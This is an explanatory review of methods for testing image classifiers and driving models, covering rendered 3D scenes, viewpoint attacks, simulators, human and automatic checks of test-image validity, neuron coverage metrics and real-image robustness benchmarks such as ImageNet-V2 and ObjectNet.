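3DB is a program for building such tests. The user supplies meshes and backgrounds and chooses which settings to vary, and the program renders the scenes, runs the model and summarises the errors. Leclerc and colleagues used it to test a ResNet-18 on objects from 16 ImageNet classes. When they covered mugs, lemons and other objects with animal skins, the model's accuracy fell by 90% to 95% on pictures it had previously got right. The model mostly classified the objects by their skin rather than their shape.

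To check the results outside the simulator, they obtained a 3D model of a real studio and of several objects. For each object they chose ten rendered scenes, five that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong. They then rebuilt the scenes in the studio, using a phone app to match the position, and photographed them. In 85% of cases, the classifier was either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both. This is well above the 50% expected if the two results were unrelated, given the even split of scenes. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer, whose reflections are hard to reproduce. The check covered only one room and one fairly weak classifier.

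Many real objects have no ready-made mesh. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, instead trained a neural radiance field (NeRF) for each object. This is a network that learns from ordinary photographs what colour and density each point in space has, and can then draw the object from new viewpoints. ViewFool looks for a whole region of bad viewpoints by maximising

E[L(f(R(v)), y)] + λH(p(v))

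Here *v* is a list of six camera settings, p(v) is the distribution the program draws them from, and E is the average over that distribution. L is the classifier's loss on the rendered picture. The entropy H is larger when the distribution is more spread out, and λ sets its weight. A wide region of viewpoints is more useful than a single one because nobody can hold a camera in exactly the right place. An error that persists across many viewpoints is also less likely to come from a small flaw in the NeRF.

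Dong and colleagues measured the effect of such flaws on 100 synthetic objects by rendering each from both the NeRF and the original mesh. At the worst viewpoints, ResNet-50 misclassified 98% of the NeRF images and 91% of the mesh images, so the NeRF's flaws account for roughly seven points. ResNet-50 misclassified 54% of images from random viewpoints within the same limits, a much lower error rate than Inception-v3 had on the random poses of Alcorn and colleagues. The two studies used different objects and classifiers, and ViewFool also has narrower limits, which are meant to keep the object recognisable.

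The researchers then photographed eight real objects with a phone, trained a NeRF for each, and filmed each object from around its worst viewpoint. ResNet-50 misclassified 81% to 100% of the video frames for seven of the objects. It misclassified no frames of the orange, which looks much the same from every side.

ViewFool also provides a fixed test set of 10,000 images from misleading viewpoints and reports results for 40 classifiers. Most scored between 70% and 80% on ordinary views, and none reached 50% on the new ones. Models trained to resist small pixel changes also did poorly, which fits other evidence that adversarial training does not protect against coarse changes. The viewpoints were chosen to fool a ResNet-50, so the scores show that different models share the weakness, but they don't measure how often it would matter in use.

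### Newer models

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people and models on rendered images of 51 objects, upright and rotated, without a background. Both chose between two names for each image, so guessing would score 50%. People with unlimited time chose correctly for 98.9% of the rotated objects, so most of these images have a clear label, at least when the right name is one of the options. Five strong image classifiers averaged 99.6% on upright objects and 67.1% on rotated ones. They still did well when the objects were tilted by only 10 degrees, so the rendering did not cause the errors.

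Another classifier, EfficientNet, had misclassified nearly half the rotated pictures, but in earlier work it failed on only 14.5% of random poses. Weighting the results to match this rate would raise the five classifiers' average accuracy to about 76%, still far below people's.

Vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text, varied much more. Of three released in 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7% on rotated objects, GPT-4o 84.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.5%. In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) made misleading 3D changes from single photographs and reproduced them with physical objects. These also fooled several vision-language models.

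Tests of newer models mostly measure other things. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) measured how well models mark out objects in a picture as the viewpoint becomes more extreme. DINOv3 and CLIP did best overall, while SigLIP2 got much worse. *Ultimate3D* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash on which way an object faces, where the camera is and how close the shot is. An open model, Gemma-4-31B, did better than both after extra training on rendered examples.

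*Ultimate3D* also checked the failures that models shared against human answers. For questions about the object's direction, people gave the expected answer in 83% to 93% of these cases, so most of those failures were real errors. For questions about the camera's position and the type of shot, people gave the expected answer in only 43% to 70% of cases. The renderer's settings were exact, but the researchers' labels for them were imprecise. For example, the answer key counts a camera 16 degrees above the object as "top" and one at 14 degrees as "horizontal", a difference that nobody can see.

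Ordinary image classifiers clearly still have trouble recognising objects in unusual poses, although the newest designs that Galella and colleagues tested date from 2022. General models of 2026 still misjudge which way objects face, but this does not mean that they fail to recognise rotated objects. Gemini's score in 2024 suggests that the best general models may recognise them about as well as people do.

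### When a model error becomes a crash

Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer per picture, a driving model steers a car through thousands of frames. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of test for lane-keeping models. A model-level test examines the model by itself. In a system-level test, the model drives a simulated car along a road, and a failure is an event such as leaving the road or hitting a pedestrian.

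Errors on single frames don't reliably predict how the car will drive. At 36 kilometres an hour and 20 frames a second, a car moves half a metre between frames, so one badly wrong steering command hardly matters if the next is right. An uncorrected heading error of one degree puts the car 1.7 metres off course after 100 metres, even though it looks harmless in any single frame. Misread frames are therefore useful for finding places to investigate, but counting them doesn't show how many crashes are likely.

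A system can also fail when its vision is correct. *VLAN* (2026) tests vision-language models on guiding pedestrians around obstacles inserted into 3D reconstructions of real places. The obstacles look less realistic than their surroundings, but the three models whose answers the researchers inspected consistently named them correctly. In some cases a model identified the obstacle but still recommended the wrong action, a failure that a test of recognition alone would miss.

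Testing a whole system can reveal large failures. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested models that control robot arms from camera images and written instructions. Their success rate fell from 95% to below 30% after modest changes to factors such as the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position.

### Simulated cars and physical cars

A simulated crash is evidence about a real car only if the simulator behaves enough like the road. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) tested this with a small physical car and a faithful simulated copy, or digital twin. It compared how the two drove and whether failures in one also occurred in the other, under both accidental disturbances and deliberate attacks. Important differences remained even though the copy was faithful. In some test set-ups, however, the simulated result carried over to the physical car, or the model's uncertainty in the simulator helped predict what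 the physical car would do, so a tester could skip the physical test.

An easier check is to repeat the test in a second simulator. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) did this for a pedestrian-detection system by moving both the system and the search for failures from one industrial simulator to another. If a failure occurs in only one simulator, the tester has reason to suspect the simulator.

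Simulators also offer a limited choice of scenery and weather. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) adds more by altering the simulator's camera images while the model drives. The researchers compared three methods: editing the image from a written instruction, redrawing part of it, and redrawing part of it while following the outlines of the original. They removed conditions that would change the correct driving action and sorted the remaining 52 by how unfamiliar they were to the driving model.

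Editing simulator frames with a diffusion model combines the simulator's record of where the car is with the diffusion model's variety, but it also introduces the diffusion model's mistakes. If an edit that adds snow moves the edge of the road by a metre, a driving model that follows the new edge will leave the simulated road, and the test will record a crash. The simulator cannot detect the mistake because its own road has not moved. Filtering out whole conditions in advance reduces the risk, but a generally safe condition can still produce a bad frame.

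### The limits of a modelled world

A rendered scene can include only objects that someone has modeled in 3D, and artists model some things far more often than others. Galella and colleagues' collection covers more than 80% of ImageNet's vehicle, furniture and musical instrument classes, but only about 13% of its mammal classes and five of its 118 dog breeds. Dong and colleagues used only rigid objects. Image generators such as BigGAN and text-to-image models can draw a husky as easily as a screwdriver, so they remain more practical for animals.

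Rendered pictures can also be too easy. *PoseBench* (2026) tested how well models find pictures that show an object in a similar pose, on a scale where 1 is perfect. DINOv2 scored 0.932 on rendered pictures and 0.736 on real ones, and the other model families' scores fell by 22% to 40%. DINOv1 scored slightly higher than the newer DINOv3 on rendered pictures (0.918 against 0.912) but clearly lower on real ones (0.626 against 0.692), so a tester who used only renderings would have picked the worse of the two.

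A search can vary only the settings that somebody has built, and this limit is the hardest to notice. Galella and colleagues' program does not yet support objects that partly hide one another, or changes of texture. Leclerc and colleagues found a missing setting when 3DB showed that their classifier did worse on a mug when its inside was visible. They looked through ImageNet, noticed that its mugs usually contain coffee, and in less than a day one of them added a setting that fills the mug with water, milk or coffee. The classifier's prediction stayed the same across all the liquids from only 20.7% of viewpoints, and it was most likely to be "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee.

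The model recognised the rendered mug only 13.4% of the time in a simple pose on a white background, so its answers may have been unusually easy to change. The larger problem is that the original search could never have found the effect of the coffee, because every mug in it was empty.

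## Human judgement and automatic scores of test quality

A renderer records which objects are in a scene but not whether a person could recognise them, and a generator records neither. To assess test images, researchers therefore show them to people or use a program as a substitute for people. They also score whole sets of images automatically, by counting failures or by measuring how many parts of the model the images activate. These automatic methods have mostly performed poorly when researchers checked them.

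### Five generators and 220 assessors

Riccio and Tonella compared five programs:

- **DeepXplore**, introduced in *DeepXplore* (2017), changes a picture's brightness or covers small parts of it.
- **DLFuzz** adds faint noise to the pixels.
- **Sinvad** adds a random number to one element of a latent code at a time. It keeps changes that make the classifier less sure, or that make its activations less like those for training pictures.
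- **Feature Perturbations** is the method of Dunn and colleagues, which changes the activations in a generator's early layers.
- **DeepJanus** converts a handwritten digit into a vector drawing, moves the control points of its strokes, and turns the drawing back into pixels.

Each program made 100 images from handwritten 5s (MNIST) and 100 from 5s in photographs of house numbers (SVHN). All the programs except DeepJanus also made 20 images from photographs of pizzas (ImageNet). DeepJanus was left out because the researchers found no good way to describe complex photographs as drawings. All the images had caused a classifier to make an error.

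The researchers then recruited 220 people through Mechanical Turk, and two of them judged each image. For digits, they chose one of the ten digits or "not a digit". For pizzas, they chose between pizza, the classifier's answer, another real object and no real object. Every survey included one picture with an obvious answer, and the researchers accepted a survey only if the participant judged that picture correctly. The researchers also left out images when assessors disagreed about validity. In the table, "label kept" is the share of valid images that still showed a 5 or a pizza.

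| Generator | MNIST: valid | MNIST: label kept | SVHN: valid | SVHN: label kept | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

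A valid test image may no longer match its seed's label. Most of the house-number images that Sinvad generated looked like house numbers, but only six of the 67 valid ones still showed a 5. A tester who trusted the seed labels would have reported 100 failures. DeepXplore produced 41 true failures on the same task, although it also made some images almost entirely white or black.

Some of the losses on SVHN may come from the original photographs, which are tiny, often blurred and sometimes include parts of neighbouring digits. Even DLFuzz, which makes only faint changes, kept the label in only half of the valid images. The study does not report how well people read the unaltered house numbers, so it is unclear how much of the loss the generators caused.

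### One method, three different rates

Feature Perturbations kept the label in 54% of valid images on MNIST, 46% on SVHN and 100% on ImageNet, compared with about 80% in the ImageNet study that Dunn and colleagues ran themselves. The 100% comes from only 20 pictures of one class, pizza. A method that keeps the label 86% of the time would still keep it in all 20 pictures about 5% of the time. At a rate of 80%, this would happen only about 1% of the time, so pizzas are probably easier than the average class. Maryam and colleagues also found a larger share of true failures among BigGAN's pizzas than among its teddy bears.

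The gap between digits and photographs is too large to be due to chance. One likely cause is that digits resemble one another. For example, closing one curve turns a 5 into a 6, while turning a pizza into a goldfish would take a much larger change.

The classifier's accuracy probably matters too. The search stops when the classifier first mislabels the picture. A weak classifier does this while the picture still clearly shows its original class, but a very accurate one may keep the original label until the picture no longer shows that class. Duan and colleagues measured accuracies of about 99% for two digit classifiers and 74% for VGG19, an ImageNet classifier closely related to the one Riccio and Tonella used. In an earlier human study, Riccio and Tonella found that images made to fool a good model were more often invalid than images made to fool a poor one.

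The two studies also counted differently. Dunn and colleagues' 80% applies only to seeds that passed a vote by their judges. Riccio and Tonella report no such check, so some of the labels they counted as lost may have been wrong from the start. Riccio and Tonella also left out disagreements, which affected a quarter of the Feature Perturbations images on SVHN. If all of those count against the method, only 28 of its 100 SVHN images were true failures.

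Sinvad and Feature Perturbations both work inside a generator, but Sinvad's images kept their labels far less often on SVHN. Riccio and Tonella suggest this is because Feature Perturbations keeps the generator's activations within the range seen in training and Sinvad does not.

### Validators based on reconstruction

Having two people look at every image is slow, so Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a VAE trained on the same images as the classifier. The VAE has learned to rebuild only images like those in its training data, so a poor copy of a test image suggests that the image is unlike them. The validator rejects an image if the quality of its copy falls below a fixed threshold.

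DAIV and SelfOracle set this threshold differently. DAIV needs a second set of images from outside the task, such as pictures of clothes for a digit classifier, and picks the threshold that best separates the two sets. SelfOracle needs only the training images. It fits a gamma distribution to their reconstruction errors and sets the threshold based on the share of ordinary images the tester allows it to wrongly reject. Riccio and Tonella set this share at 0.01%.

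On average, the validators agreed with people 78% of the time, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But most of the images were valid, so a program that accepted every image would have agreed with people 88% of the time, averaged the same way.

A more useful measure is how many invalid images the validators caught. Of the 95 images that people rejected, DAIV also rejected 40 and SelfOracle 29, but nearly all of these were house numbers made by DeepJanus. DeepJanus draws house numbers as black-and-white outlines, and both validators rejected almost every one, including 46 that people could read. Of the 65 invalid images from the other programs, DAIV caught 10 and SelfOracle none.

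On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including four from Sinvad that people described as showing no real object. ImageNet is so varied that a VAE trained on it learns to rebuild almost any combination of edges, colours and textures, including a meaningless patchwork. The pictures DAIV used from outside ImageNet were of celebrities' faces, which share many of these features, so no threshold separated them well from ImageNet images.

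The opposite error occurred on MNIST, where DAIV rejected 59 of 99 DLFuzz digits, all of which people could read. Every training digit has a black background, so a little grey noise makes the VAE's copy much worse. Riccio and Tonella suggest also training the VAE on slightly noisy pictures, which might fix this problem but would not help with labels. Neither validator checks whether a 5 has become a 6, and a VAE rebuilds a clean 6 well.

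### People also misread small pixel changes

A small limit on pixel changes is supposed to keep the original label correct, so that no one has to check it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this on their own CIFAR-10 model, which leads RobustBench. With a limit of 8/255, the attacks fooled the model on 2,629 of 10,000 pictures. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then classified each of these altered pictures and rated their confidence as high or low. The researchers accepted a picture if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

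By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 recorded failures (28%) were not true failures. Some of these pictures showed no clear object. In 39% of the 727, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, so the picture had apparently come to look like another class. Excluding all 727 raises the model's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%.

Human participants gave the original label for about 64% of the altered pictures. If they had correctly classified all the pictures that the model got right, their accuracy over the whole test set would have been 90.46%. The team had separately estimated how accuracy under attack grows with model size and training data, and found it would level off at about 90%, however much computing power developers used. A test in which a tenth of the labels no longer fit the pictures would produce both figures, though they may have different causes.

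Three researchers are a very small panel, and the pictures are only 32 pixels wide. Picture size cannot fully explain their errors, though, because the same people did clearly better on the unaltered versions. The model's robustness is a more likely cause. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues, which found that perturbations fool people more easily when the attacked network is pixel-robust. An invisible pattern can fool an ordinary network, but fooling a robust one takes a change that starts to look like the wrong class. As with the digit classifiers, the labels become less reliable as the model improves.

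### Label preservation compared

The next table lists the human checks of the main methods. For Maryam and colleagues, it combines the teddy bear and pizza images made with the larger step.

| Images | Study | Images judged | Question | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator activations, ImageNet | Dunn and colleagues | About 139 for each of 16 combinations of classifier and layers | Does it show the intended class, something else, something unclear or nothing meaningful? | About 80% |
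| Generator activations, MNIST | Riccio and Tonella | 93 | Which digit is it, if any? | 54% |
| Generator activations, SVHN | Riccio and Tonella | 61 | Which digit is it, if any? | 46% |
| Generator activations, pizzas | Riccio and Tonella | 20 | Pizza, the classifier's answer, another object or none? | 100% |
| Evolutionary search with a GAN, ImageNet | Maryam and colleagues | 184 | Which class is it, if any? | 36% |
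| Evolutionary search with a diffusion model, ImageNet | Maryam and colleagues | 160 | Which class is it, if any? | 68% |
| Mixed codes, MNIST, without truncation | Merabishvili and colleagues | 25 | Is it a valid example of the original class? | 44% |
| Mixed codes, MNIST, with truncation (ψ = 0.6) | Merabishvili and colleagues | 25 | Is it a valid example of the original class? | 80% |
| Gradients through a diffusion model (HyNeA), ImageNet | Weissl and colleagues | 20 | Does the original label still apply? | 79% |
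| Photographs edited by caption | Prabhu and colleagues | 50 | Is the original label still plausible? | 95% |
| Pixel changes up to 8/255, CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 2,629 | Which of the ten classes is it, and how sure are you? | 72% |

Riccio and Tonella's percentages are shares of the valid images, whereas Maryam and colleagues include all failures in the denominator, so unrecognisable images lower their percentages. As a share of all failures, the MNIST figure for generator activations would be 50% or slightly more, depending on how the tester counts six disagreements.

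The 95% for edited photographs covers all the edits, including those that did not fool a model. Among those that did, the original label is probably wrong more often.

The wording of the question also affects the answers. "Is the original label still plausible?" suggests an answer and sets a low bar, so a person may agree that a shape could be a 5 but call it a 6 when choosing freely. No two research teams asked quite the same question about the same kind of picture, so the table is more useful as evidence that checks are necessary than as a ranking of the methods.

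### Language models as judges

A vision-language model can answer the same questions as a person at much lower cost, and it can check both an image's validity and its label. GPT-4 checked labels poorly in the CIFAR-10 study, where it gave the original label for 44% of the altered pictures, 20 percentage points below the human average. Its answers also helped to decide which pictures counted as valid, so some of the 727 might have counted as valid with a better judge.

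Newer models do better on larger pictures. In the 2026 explanation-driven test of Ding and colleagues, the automatic judge nearly always agreed with two people, but the comparison covered only tests on which those two people agreed. It therefore left out the doubtful cases, where testers most need help. The models Chen and colleagues tried for Detect were better at relabelling pictures than at judging which changes were relevant.

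As with the validators, the share of human-rejected images that the judge also rejects is more informative than overall agreement. Vision-language models may be especially likely to accept images that people reject, because their mistakes tend to match what pictures usually show. On pictures altered to contradict expectations, GPT-5 gave the expected but wrong answer about half the time. A judge that makes this kind of mistake might report a typewriter's space bar in a picture after an edit had removed the typewriter. In October 2026, Wang, Wu and colleagues still relied on people to check their edited pictures.

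### Neuron coverage

Other scores describe a whole set of tests. For ordinary software, the best known is code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. A line that no test has run may contain an undetected bug. Code coverage is little use for a neural network, which runs the same code for every picture. DeepXplore reports that one random input reached 100% code coverage in most of the systems tested.

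They proposed neuron coverage instead. A neuron is a single unit of the network, and an image activates it if the neuron's output is above a threshold *t*:

coverage = (neurons that at least one test image activates) / (all neurons)

Suppose a network has four neurons, A to D, and *t* is 0.5.

| Image | A | B | C | D | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 50% |
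| 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 75% |

The third image adds nothing to the coverage, even if the model gets it wrong. A program that tries to raise coverage would next look for an image that activates C. With a threshold of 0.25, the first two images would already cover all four neurons.

*DeepXplore* combines this score with a different approach to the oracle problem. The program takes several models trained separately for the same task and an unlabelled picture on which they agree. It then uses gradients to change the picture so that one model becomes less confident in the shared answer, the others stay confident, and a neuron that no earlier test has reached is activated. If two models then disagree, at least one is presumably wrong, so nobody has to label the picture. The program found about one such picture per second on a laptop. But it cannot detect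 a mistake that all the models share, and Riccio and Tonella had to adapt it to test a single classifier.

Neuron coverage depends heavily on how the tester measures it. DeepXplore's developers found that all 10,000 MNIST test images covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly 100%, and reports that there were still failures to find after that point. The activation threshold is one reason for such differences. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured coverage for sets of 100 images on eight networks. The average was 86% with a threshold of 0 and 1.2% with a threshold of 0.75.

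### Stricter kinds of coverage

Later criteria are harder to satisfy. One divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. In *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues adapt a rule for testing aircraft software to pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. In the basic version, two test images cover a pair if both neurons switch on or off between the images while every other neuron in the first neuron's layer stays as it was. This tests whether the first neuron affects the second, not just whether both can be active.

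Surprise coverage measures how widely test images vary in their distance from the training data. This distance is calculated between the activations that a test image produces in the model and those that the training images produce. The range of distances is divided into bins, and the score is the percentage of bins that contain at least one test image. If the tests fall into six of ten bins, surprise coverage is 60%. By this measure, a good test set should include images ranging from familiar to strange.

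Latent space coverage can be measured without the model under test. A VAE turns each test image into a code made of several numbers, and coverage is the share of possible combinations of value ranges that occur in the test set. For example, if a code has three numbers with five ranges each, each of the three pairs of numbers has 25 combinations, for a total of 75. A test set that contains 30 of them has 40% coverage. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) describes this measure, called Input Domain Coverage, as strongly correlated with fault detection.

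Their own paper examines Neural Coverage (NLC), a leading criterion from 2023 that has no thresholds or bins. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of the outputs. If two images produce outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two images with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the set still includes the original two. NLC's developers avoided such drops by ignoring any image that would lower the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If the +5 and −5 images come first, the program keeps all four images and the score is 62.5, but in the opposite order it keeps only two and the score is 100. In experiments on real networks, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot tell when to stop.

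### Whether coverage finds faults

Harel-Canada and colleagues directly tested whether raising neuron coverage leads to better tests. They added a term to two standard pixel attacks that rewards even activation across a layer, so that the attack would activate inactive neurons as well as fool the model. By varying the weight of this term and other settings, they made 2,095 test sets with more than 200,000 images. They calculated 64 correlations between coverage and the share of images that fooled the model, one for each combination of network, attack and threshold.

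Of the 64 correlations, 33 were negative and only two were strongly positive (0.7 or more), both from the same small digit network under the same attack. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural and the model's answers less varied. In one set with equal numbers of each digit, the attack raised coverage by about 40%, but the model then classified 45% of the images as 8s. An 8 activates more of the network than most digits do, so pushing images towards an 8 was an easy way to raise coverage.

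Part of the negative result follows from the design, because an attack with two goals will usually do worse at each than an attack with one. The attacks succeeded on 65% of images on average without the coverage term, and on 35% when that term had its heaviest weight. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using neuron coverage to guide a search, but weaker evidence about whether coverage can reveal gaps in a set of images collected for another reason.

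Other studies also question the value of using coverage to guide test generation. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that coverage-guided programs found faults mainly because they also searched for adversarial examples. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated an earlier comparison with four datasets and nine models, and again found that coverage-guided programs exposed fewer defects than plain gradient attacks.

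Invalid images make the problem worse. Riccio and Tonella cite work by Dola and colleagues, who found that generators that change pixels produce many invalid images and that these images raise coverage. This is unsurprising, because a nearly white rectangle can activate neurons that no photograph activates.

Kim and colleagues object to judging coverage by fault finding. They argue that a set made up entirely of adversarial images should have low coverage because it leaves most ordinary inputs untested, even though it reveals many failures. Coverage and fault finding are then separate qualities, and a good test set needs both. This defence is reasonable, but a tester still needs some evidence that the uncovered parts of a network are worth reaching. Planted faults may be a better guide. Riccio and Tonella report finding more real faults with generators guided by how many planted faults their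 tests expose than with generators guided by neuron coverage.

### Counting failures

Many papers count failing images, which misleads even if every image is a true failure. Suppose one program makes 1,000 pictures of huskies on snow that a classifier calls wolves, and another makes 40 failing pictures that reveal eight unrelated weaknesses. The first program's count is 25 times as high, but the developer learns far more from the second. *DeepXplore* similarly warns that a search for disagreements may keep finding the same underlying cause.

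A search that starts from the same seeds again and again is especially likely to repeat itself. In the experiments of Duan and colleagues, the anchor method found about 30 failures per seed for one digit classifier. They therefore report three further scores:

- **Seed coverage** is the share of seeds that produce at least one failure. It was 100% for the anchor method, at least 98% for Mimicry and between 29% and 44% for Sinvad. With so many attempts per seed, it hardly separates the two better methods.
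- **Failure diversity** is the number of different wrong labels that the failures from one seed receive.
- **Confusion-pair diversity** applies when two models disagree. It counts the different pairs of labels that they give, of which there are at most 45 for ten classes. To keep a program from winning just by producing more failures, the researchers also compare equal-sized samples.

The last two scores treat each distinct wrong label as a separate fault, which is only roughly right. A classifier that relies too much on blue backgrounds may call one bird a boat and another a shark, and the scores would count this single fault twice. A classifier may also mislabel a palace as a "castle" because of the clouds in one picture and the towers in another, and the scores would count these two faults as one.

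Testers can instead measure how much the images differ from one another, but the result depends on the measure they use. Kim and colleagues discuss a set of 10,000 pictures made by adding random noise to 100 originals. A person would see mostly duplicates, but measured by network activations, the set may be more varied than 10,000 separate photographs. Distances between pixels or latent codes could give other rankings.

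Grouping failures by shared features comes closer to what a developer needs. Riccio and Tonella describe a study by Attaoui and colleagues in which people looked at groups of similar failing images and tried to name the common cause. Participants did no worse with five images than with ten to fifteen, so a few examples of each fault are probably enough. But two groups that look different may still share a cause. Under Dunn and colleagues' rule, two failures come from the same fault if one repair removes both. This rule does not rely on appearance, but it requires the developer to repair the model before counting its faults.

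## Comparison with real photographs and repair of models

A person can confirm that a generated picture shows a dragonfly and that a classifier got it wrong, but this doesn't show how the classifier will do on photographs of dragonflies. To find out, researchers need to test the same models on generated images and on real images that are difficult in known ways. A developer also needs to know whether a model trained on generated images performs better on real ones.

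### Four collections of real images

Researchers often test ImageNet classifiers on four collections of images from outside the original dataset. The drops in the table come from the papers that introduced these collections and apply to models from the 2010s, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

| Collection | Images | ImageNet classes covered | First reported drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
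| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11 to 14 points |
| ObjectNet | 50,000 | 113 | 40% to 45% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | 56 points (ResNet-50) |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | About 90 points (DenseNet-121) |

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built ImageNet-V2 by repeating the steps that had produced ImageNet's own test images. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and paid people on Mechanical Turk to check them under the original instructions. Every model did worse on the new set, but the ranking hardly changed. The new accuracy, in per cent, closely followed a straight line:

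new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A model that scores 76% on the original images should therefore score about 64% on the new ones. Chance would move a score based on 10,000 images by only about one point. If years of tuning models to the old test images had caused the gap, the newest models would have lost the most accuracy, but they tended to lose less. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, models scored almost exactly as they had on the original images. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) cites a later analysis by Engstrom and colleagues, which corrected for biases in how the new set was built and reduced the drop to 3.6 points.

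Barbu, Mayo and colleagues built *ObjectNet* (2019) by having people photograph objects in their own homes. Each person received random instructions on which background to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. Every photograph comes with a record of these settings, so a tester can study each factor separately, much as with a renderer. The collection has no training set, and its terms forbid adjusting any model on its images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) note in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that accuracy still fell substantially after allowing for the labels that another researcher had questioned.

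ImageNet-R consists of paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions, which ImageNet's annotators were told to leave out. Hendrycks and colleagues found the images with searches such as "lighthouse cartoon", and both paid workers and graduate students checked the results. A ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of the renditions, compared with 7.9% of ordinary pictures of the same classes.

ImageNet-A is different because Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues selected its photographs using the errors of one kind of model (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019). For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 photographs. They ran two ResNet-50 classifiers on ten crops of each photograph and removed it if any crop was classified correctly, or if either classifier gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. This left 8,925 photographs, and a limit on how often the same confusion could appear cut them to 1,452,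 from which people chose 80 clear ones. The students who built the set could identify about 90% of its images, so most of the errors are true failures. But the 80 dragonfly pictures are only about one in a thousand of the original photographs, so they are far from typical.

The selection also affects comparisons between models. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to the 0.5% expected by chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. A modern model should therefore do far better than the 2% that DenseNet-121 scored, even if its weaknesses on other photographs have shrunk much less. The same problem affects any set of generated images that keeps only one model's failures, such as ViewFool's.

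### Whether artificial changes predict natural ones

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to see whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to real images. More accurate models tend to do better on every test, so a simple comparison of scores would mostly measure general accuracy. To remove this effect, they defined effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

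Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model *f* on the standard test set and acc₂ is its accuracy on the new one. The function β gives the accuracy that an ordinary model with the same acc₁ would have on the new set. If β gives 64% for ImageNet-V2 and the model scores 66%, its effective robustness is two percentage points.

A training method can raise ρ while making the model worse if it lowers acc₁ a lot and acc₂ a little. The researchers therefore also measured relative robustness, the change in acc₂ that the method causes. Both measures are needed to judge adversarial training, for example. On one set of nearly identical video frames, pixel-robust models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but pixel-robust ResNet-50s were 8.5 points less accurate on these frames than an ordinary ResNet-50.

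The main result was that robustness to artificial changes hardly predicted robustness on ImageNet-V2. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, and −0.05 for norm-bounded attacks. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation between models. Training on much larger datasets was the only method that helped with several natural shifts, but it did not always work. One model trained on 300 million extra images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

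Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 is hard to predict because models showed so little of it. Among models at least as accurate as ResNet-50, the leading ones had only one or two points. But Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions with the other natural shifts they studied, so the small effect on ImageNet-V2 can explain only part of the result.

Hendrycks and colleagues disputed an early version of these findings. They introduced DeepAugment, which passes each training picture through an image-to-image network while randomly changing that network's weights and activations. The method resembles that of Dunn and colleagues but does not search for failures. Training on both the original and distorted pictures lowered a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 57.8%. Adding AugMix, which combines simple edits, lowered it to 53.2%. They also collected 1,000 blurry photographs and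 found that robustness to artificial blur correlated with performance on real blur.

None of the same methods helped much when the location changed. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs of shopfronts in North America and tested them on shopfronts in France, and error rates roughly doubled. DeepAugment alters texture, which also distinguishes paintings from photographs, but it does not reproduce the differences between American and French shopfronts.

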